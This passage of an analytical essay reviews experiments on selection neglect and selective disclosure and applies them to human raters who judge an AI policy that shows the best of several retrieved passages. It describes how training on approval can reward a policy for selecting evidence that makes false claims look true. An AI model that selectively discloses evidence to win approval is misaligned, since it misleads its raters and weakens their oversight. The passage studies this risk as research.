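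Advisors moved investors in the direction they were paid to, even when investors knew the advisor had no more information than they did. Strategically sophisticated investors would have had no reason to listen. Investors moved closer to the advisor's claim when the advisor's account fit the record better. Advisors adjusted the date and the earlier chance of success to improve the fit. When investors had to choose between an advisor's account and the true process, 49 percent chose the advisor's.

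Barron and Fries also varied how well a rival account fitted the data. Advisors made less biased claims when the rival account fitted better, as the theory predicts. But investors sometimes preferred an account that fitted slightly worse, and none of three interventions intended to protect them brought the average investor closer to the truth. The AEA RCT Registry's *Narrative Persuasion 3* describes a 2025 follow-up in which investors receive a warning that states whether their advisor has a conflict of interest.

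Other experiments suggest that the form of an account affects how people use it. *Causal Narratives* gave participants accounts of which variables cause which, and Aina and Schneider report that people who received several tended to average them. Aina and Schneider also cite Musolff and Zimmermann, who found that people rely on a single account more often when the calculation is harder. Raters would usually face a harder calculation than the participants with the robots, because nobody tells raters what each account implies.

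A rater could also apply tests other than fit. As Aina describes it, the receiver in a model by Ispano accepts an account only if it leaves the overall frequency of each kind of news unchanged. Under this test, a rater who has counted supportive passages on 88 percent of claims would reject both the consensus and suppression accounts, because neither predicts that frequency.

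## Whether people allow for selection in experiments

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people allow for selection, mostly using coloured balls and numbers instead of passages. As a group, participants fall between informed and naive, because they discount selected evidence but usually by too little.

People might take selected evidence at face value because they don't know the selection rule, because they know it but don't think of it while looking at the evidence, or because they think of it but can't work out what it implies. A developer would address the first problem by disclosing the rule, the second by reminding raters of it, and the third by doing the calculation for them.

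### A researcher who chooses where to look

Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection*, ran the experiment closest to the rater's task. It simplifies the medical-trial model by Di Tillio and colleagues, using two bins instead of two cities. Each bin holds 50 balls, which are all red or all blue with equal probability. A project is worth one point per red ball, so 0, 50 or 100 points. The researcher picks a bin, both players see its colour, and the evaluator either accepts the project or keeps a sure payment of 10, 40 or 70 points. The researcher earns 100 points if the evaluator accepts and nothing otherwise.

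In the first 30 rounds, the researcher picks a bin to show without knowing its colour. In the next 30, he privately learns the colour of one bin before he picks, so he can show that bin if it is red and the other one if it is blue. The evaluator knows that the researcher has this information.

If the researcher picks a bin blind and it is red, the project is worth 75 points out of 100 on average. If the researcher selects the bin, a red one appears in three-quarters of rounds instead of half, and the project's average value after a red bin falls to 66.7 points. An evaluator with a sure payment of 70 should therefore accept after a red bin in the first part and reject in the second. After a blue bin, the average value drops from 25 points to 0, so an evaluator with a sure payment of 10 should also switch from accepting to rejecting. A naive evaluator would accept in all four cases.

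Eighteen evaluators faced human researchers, who selected in their own favour 84 percent of the time. Another 18 faced a robot that always did so, which removed any uncertainty about the researcher's strategy. The table shows how often evaluators accepted in the two situations where informed and naive evaluators behave differently.

| Evidence and sure payment | Researcher | Accepted when picked blind | Accepted when selected |
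|---|---|---|---|
| Red bin, 70 points | Human | 51% | 46% |
| Red bin, 70 points | Robot | 65% | 46% |
| Blue bin, 10 points | Human | 60% | 43% |
| Blue bin, 10 points | Robot | 88% | 37% |

The 46 percent who accepted a selected red bin may not all have been naive. Evaluators also rejected many red bins that the researcher had picked blind, although accepting was worth 5 points more on average, so their choices were noisy or very cautious even without selection. The change between the two parts is more informative. Evaluators became clearly more sceptical when they faced the robot, but the changes with human researchers were not statistically significant.

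Some evaluators who accepted projects from human researchers may have acted reasonably. An evaluator who thinks that half of the researchers pick at random should value the project at exactly 70 after a red bin, so she could accept it because she was unsure how the researcher had picked and slightly wrong about the odds. Given how often the researchers really selected, the project was worth 68.7, so accepting it cost her little. This doesn't explain why evaluators accepted projects from the robot.

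Degan and colleagues conclude that the researcher always benefits from being able to select. Their figures support this at sure payments of 40 and 70, where overall acceptance rose from 59 to 65 percent and from 29 to 34 percent, but at 10 it stayed at about 75 percent. With informed evaluators, selection would have made the researcher worse off at both 10 and 70. The acceptance rates with the robot imply such losses, falling from 93 to 82 percent at 10 and from 38 to 35 percent at 70. In that case selection benefits the researcher only at 40, as the theory predicts.

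This suggests that knowing the rule for certain can remove the reward for selecting, but the evidence is weak. Each group was small, and the two groups' acceptance rates under selection did not differ significantly when compared directly. The published version, *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2023), keeps the contrast between human and robot persuaders.

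The evaluators' earnings are also relevant to the no-information floor. With a sure payment of 70, they could have earned 70 points by rejecting everything. They averaged 69.9 across the two groups when the researcher picked blind and 68.4 when he selected. At a sure payment of 40, selection raised their earnings from 54.2 to 57.3, because a researcher who selects shows a blue bin only when both bins are blue.

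### Evidence that is out of sight

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) told participants at the University of Bonn how the numbers they saw would be selected, and they could start only after correctly answering questions about the procedure. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned more the closer their estimate was to the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computerized source then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, and added others only if there were fewer than three.

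In one task, the participant saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so each was 70 on average, and the best estimate was 110. Someone who averaged only the visible numbers would answer 130, but the mean answer was 119. In a control group of 38 people, the screen showed a 70 in place of each missing number, and the mean answer was 110.

Enke measures neglect on a scale from 0 (correcting fully for the missing numbers) to 1 (ignoring them). The 74 participants who had to infer those numbers averaged 0.49. Across three versions of the task, though, 87 percent of the participants who used a consistent method corrected either fully or not at all.

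Most participants could do the arithmetic. When Enke asked them directly for the average of a set of numbers known to be above 100, or below it, almost 80 percent got it right. Enke therefore suspected that participants weren't thinking of the missing numbers, and tested this with further versions of the task.

In one of these, the source showed four of eight numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for. Participants still tended to average the numbers they saw, although they knew that the four missing numbers would average 100. They treated the visible numbers as all the evidence, which is a broader mistake than misunderstanding selection.

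In another comparison, every missing number was a 70, so the correction was equally easy for everyone, but the visible numbers differed. Some participants saw only 130s, while others saw mixtures such as 150, 104, 148 and 114. Neglect was higher by 0.2 to 0.3 with the mixtures. Enke attributes this to awkward numbers distracting people from what is missing. A rater working through a dense technical passage may likewise have less attention left for the passages that the policy didn't show.

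A receiver has even less to remind her of what is missing when the sender says nothing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders could disclose private information or stay silent. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. The receivers' actions were closely related to their stated beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged what silence meant rather than failing to act on a correct judgment. Senders predicted the receivers' responses accurately on average and withheld information accordingly.

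Unravelling requires receivers to assume the worst about whatever is missing, and these receivers didn't. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* finds a similar shortfall in scepticism when senders can disclose two attributes instead of one. Senders with two attributes revealed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be suspicious of anything left out, especially if a sender revealed only one attribute, but the receivers did not become more sceptical. A policy trained on approvals would learn from how raters actually respond, so it would be less likely to help them by disclosing bad news unnecessarily.

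### Knowing the rule and still misjudging the evidence

Participants can also make mistakes when they can see the selection rule. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2017) reports preliminary results from 384 people who played a game like that of the prosecutor and the judge. An urn holds two blue balls and one red. The receiver wins $2 for guessing the colour of a ball drawn from it, and the sender wins $2 if the receiver guesses red. The sender first chooses a rule for how often to send each message for each colour, and the receiver sees the rule. With full commitment, the message then follows that rule. A Bayesian receiver guesses red when her belief that the ball is red reaches 0.5, so she guesses red at most (1/3)/0.5, or two-thirds, of the time.

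Fréchette and colleagues measure how much information gets through by correlating the guess with the ball's colour. The correlation is 0 if the guess is unrelated to the colour and 1 if the guess is always right.

| Version with full commitment | Predicted by theory | Senders' actual rules with Bayesian receivers | Actual receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender may lie | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Sender may only tell the truth or stay silent | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
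| Sender may lie, receiver's cutoff is 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Receivers lost more than a third of the correlation that Bayesian receivers would have achieved when senders could lie, and about a seventh when senders could only tell the truth or stay silent. A more demanding cutoff led senders to provide somewhat better information, as the persuasion model predicts, but the receivers' guesses didn't improve.

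Receivers incurred these losses even though they knew the rule. Most behaved as if they had a cutoff and kept to it at least 90 percent of the time, but some were easier to convince than a Bayesian and others harder. When senders could lie under full commitment, receivers were also 15 percentage points less likely to guess red after a message of "blue" than after a message of "red" that justified the same belief. A label on evidence can therefore influence people even when they have been shown how little the label means.

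*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to best-of-k selection. In its game, a sender who knows the truth has N pieces of evidence and can show up to K of them to a receiver, who tries to estimate the truth. Both players know N and K. The game has six versions, in which K is 1 or 3 and N is equal to K, 10 or 50.

Receivers became more sceptical as N rose, so they did notice the selection, but their estimates were still too high in all six versions. They made larger errors when the sender had selected or concealed evidence than when the evidence was unselected. Selection and concealment led to errors of about the same size, but selection did more harm overall because senders used it far more often. Farina and colleagues find that adding a simple form of naivety to their model accounts for all these patterns. They told receivers N so that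 wrong beliefs about it could not explain the errors, and they note that outside the laboratory often only the sender knows N.

They also consider requiring senders to show exactly K pieces of evidence. This rule achieves little when N is large, because senders already fill every space with favourable evidence. In the running example, a policy that reads 50 passages can find three supportive ones for practically every claim, true or false. A rater who took the three for random draws would give the claim a probability of 0.89, when the correct figure is still 0.30. Requiring three quotations instead of one would only make the naive rater more confident.

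### What hints, feedback and experience change

The simplest remedy for not knowing the rule is to tell people the relevant probabilities. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), an earlier version of the silence experiment, found that receivers drew better inferences when they learned how often senders disclosed each level of quality. Those rates are the probabilities of disclosure under each possible truth, which an audit of a policy would also estimate. This suggests that a developer who has done the audit should give raters the results.

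A reminder helps a good deal when people know the rule but forget to apply it. Enke added a one-line hint to the instructions and the screen, telling participants to pay attention to the numbers that the source was not showing. Median neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.10 and mean neglect from 0.50 to 0.30. The hint contained no new information, so it must have worked by making participants think about something they already knew. It didn't help everyone, and Enke takes the remaining neglect as a sign that some participants also struggle with the logic of selection.

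The evidence on feedback is mixed. Enke had one group do six extra tasks first and told them the correct answers and what they would have earned. They showed no less neglect in the main tasks than people without this practice. The lesson should not have been hard to spot, because in each of the eight main tasks, someone who ignored the missing numbers would have erred toward her first guess by 10 to 23 points. In an earlier series of experiments, Enke also let participants see two other people's answers and revise their own, but few changed their answers.

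Jin and colleagues, however, describe receivers as too trusting only without repeated feedback. The results may differ because people had to learn different things. A receiver in the silence game can learn from experience what one message usually means without working out why. Enke's participants saw new numbers each time and had to discover a better method. Degan and colleagues cite a 2017 persuasion experiment by Nguyen, also a fairly simple game, in which play approached the theoretical prediction as participants gained experience.

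Raters seldom get verified outcomes for the claims they judge. If they did, they would be in the easier position, like the receivers in the silence game.

### From the laboratory to paid raters

As of 2026, no experiment seems to have shown people passages selected by an AI and varied only whether they knew how the AI selected them. The debate experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues come nearest, since their judges faced AI advisers arguing for assigned answers. But these experiments varied whether a second adviser replied to the first, not what judges knew about how an adviser chose its evidence. The missing experiment could be small. If telling raters about the selection lowered approval from 65 to 46 percent, as in the robot version of the bin game, 105 raters per group, judging one claim each, would give about an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

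Until someone runs that study, we have to rely on the laboratory results. Participants in university laboratories are typically students, and there are reasons to expect paid raters to do better. A developer can train raters, write instructions for them and keep the ones who do well. Enke found less selection neglect among participants with better school grades, so careful hiring might help a little. Raters may also know the subject. A rater who knows that a drug's trials disagree can distrust a single favourable quotation without thinking about how it was selected.

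Other differences make the rater's task harder than the participants'. The experimenters told participants the prior, how informative each piece of evidence was and what the sender could do. They also paid participants for correct answers, whereas the raters for GopherCite qualified by agreeing with the researchers. Farina and colleagues identify a minority of "deception averse" human senders, who consistently withhold their most favourable evidence when the truth is unfavourable. Training on approval alone would not produce this restraint in a policy.

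The experiments are therefore most informative about raters who have been told the selection rule. Such raters would probably be a mixture of informed and naive, with many in between. People seem closer to naive when they have to infer the rule from the sender's incentives, as with the human researchers in the bin game. None of the main experiments hid from participants that the sender could choose what to show, so they don't test raters who have no idea that selection is possible. Those raters are unlikely to do better.

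Training may still not reward selection even if some raters fail to allow for it. Suppose a developer truthfully tells raters whether a policy draws its passage at random or shows the best of five, and some naive raters ignore this. If the policy draws at random, all raters approve the 45 percent of claims that come with a supportive passage. If it shows the best of five, only the naive raters approve any claims, and they approve 88 percent. Best-of-5 therefore wins more approval only if more than 0.45/0.88 = 51 percent of raters are naive. Across three versions of Enke's task, about 23 percent of participants ignored the missing evidence completely. Raters who correct only partly would also help, since someone who makes a fifth of the correction for best-of-5 ends at a belief of 0.494 and rejects the claim.

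If the developer tells raters nothing, they respond to a supportive passage the same way under both rules. The best-of-5 policy shows such passages about twice as often, so it gets about twice as many approvals, whatever share of raters approves them.
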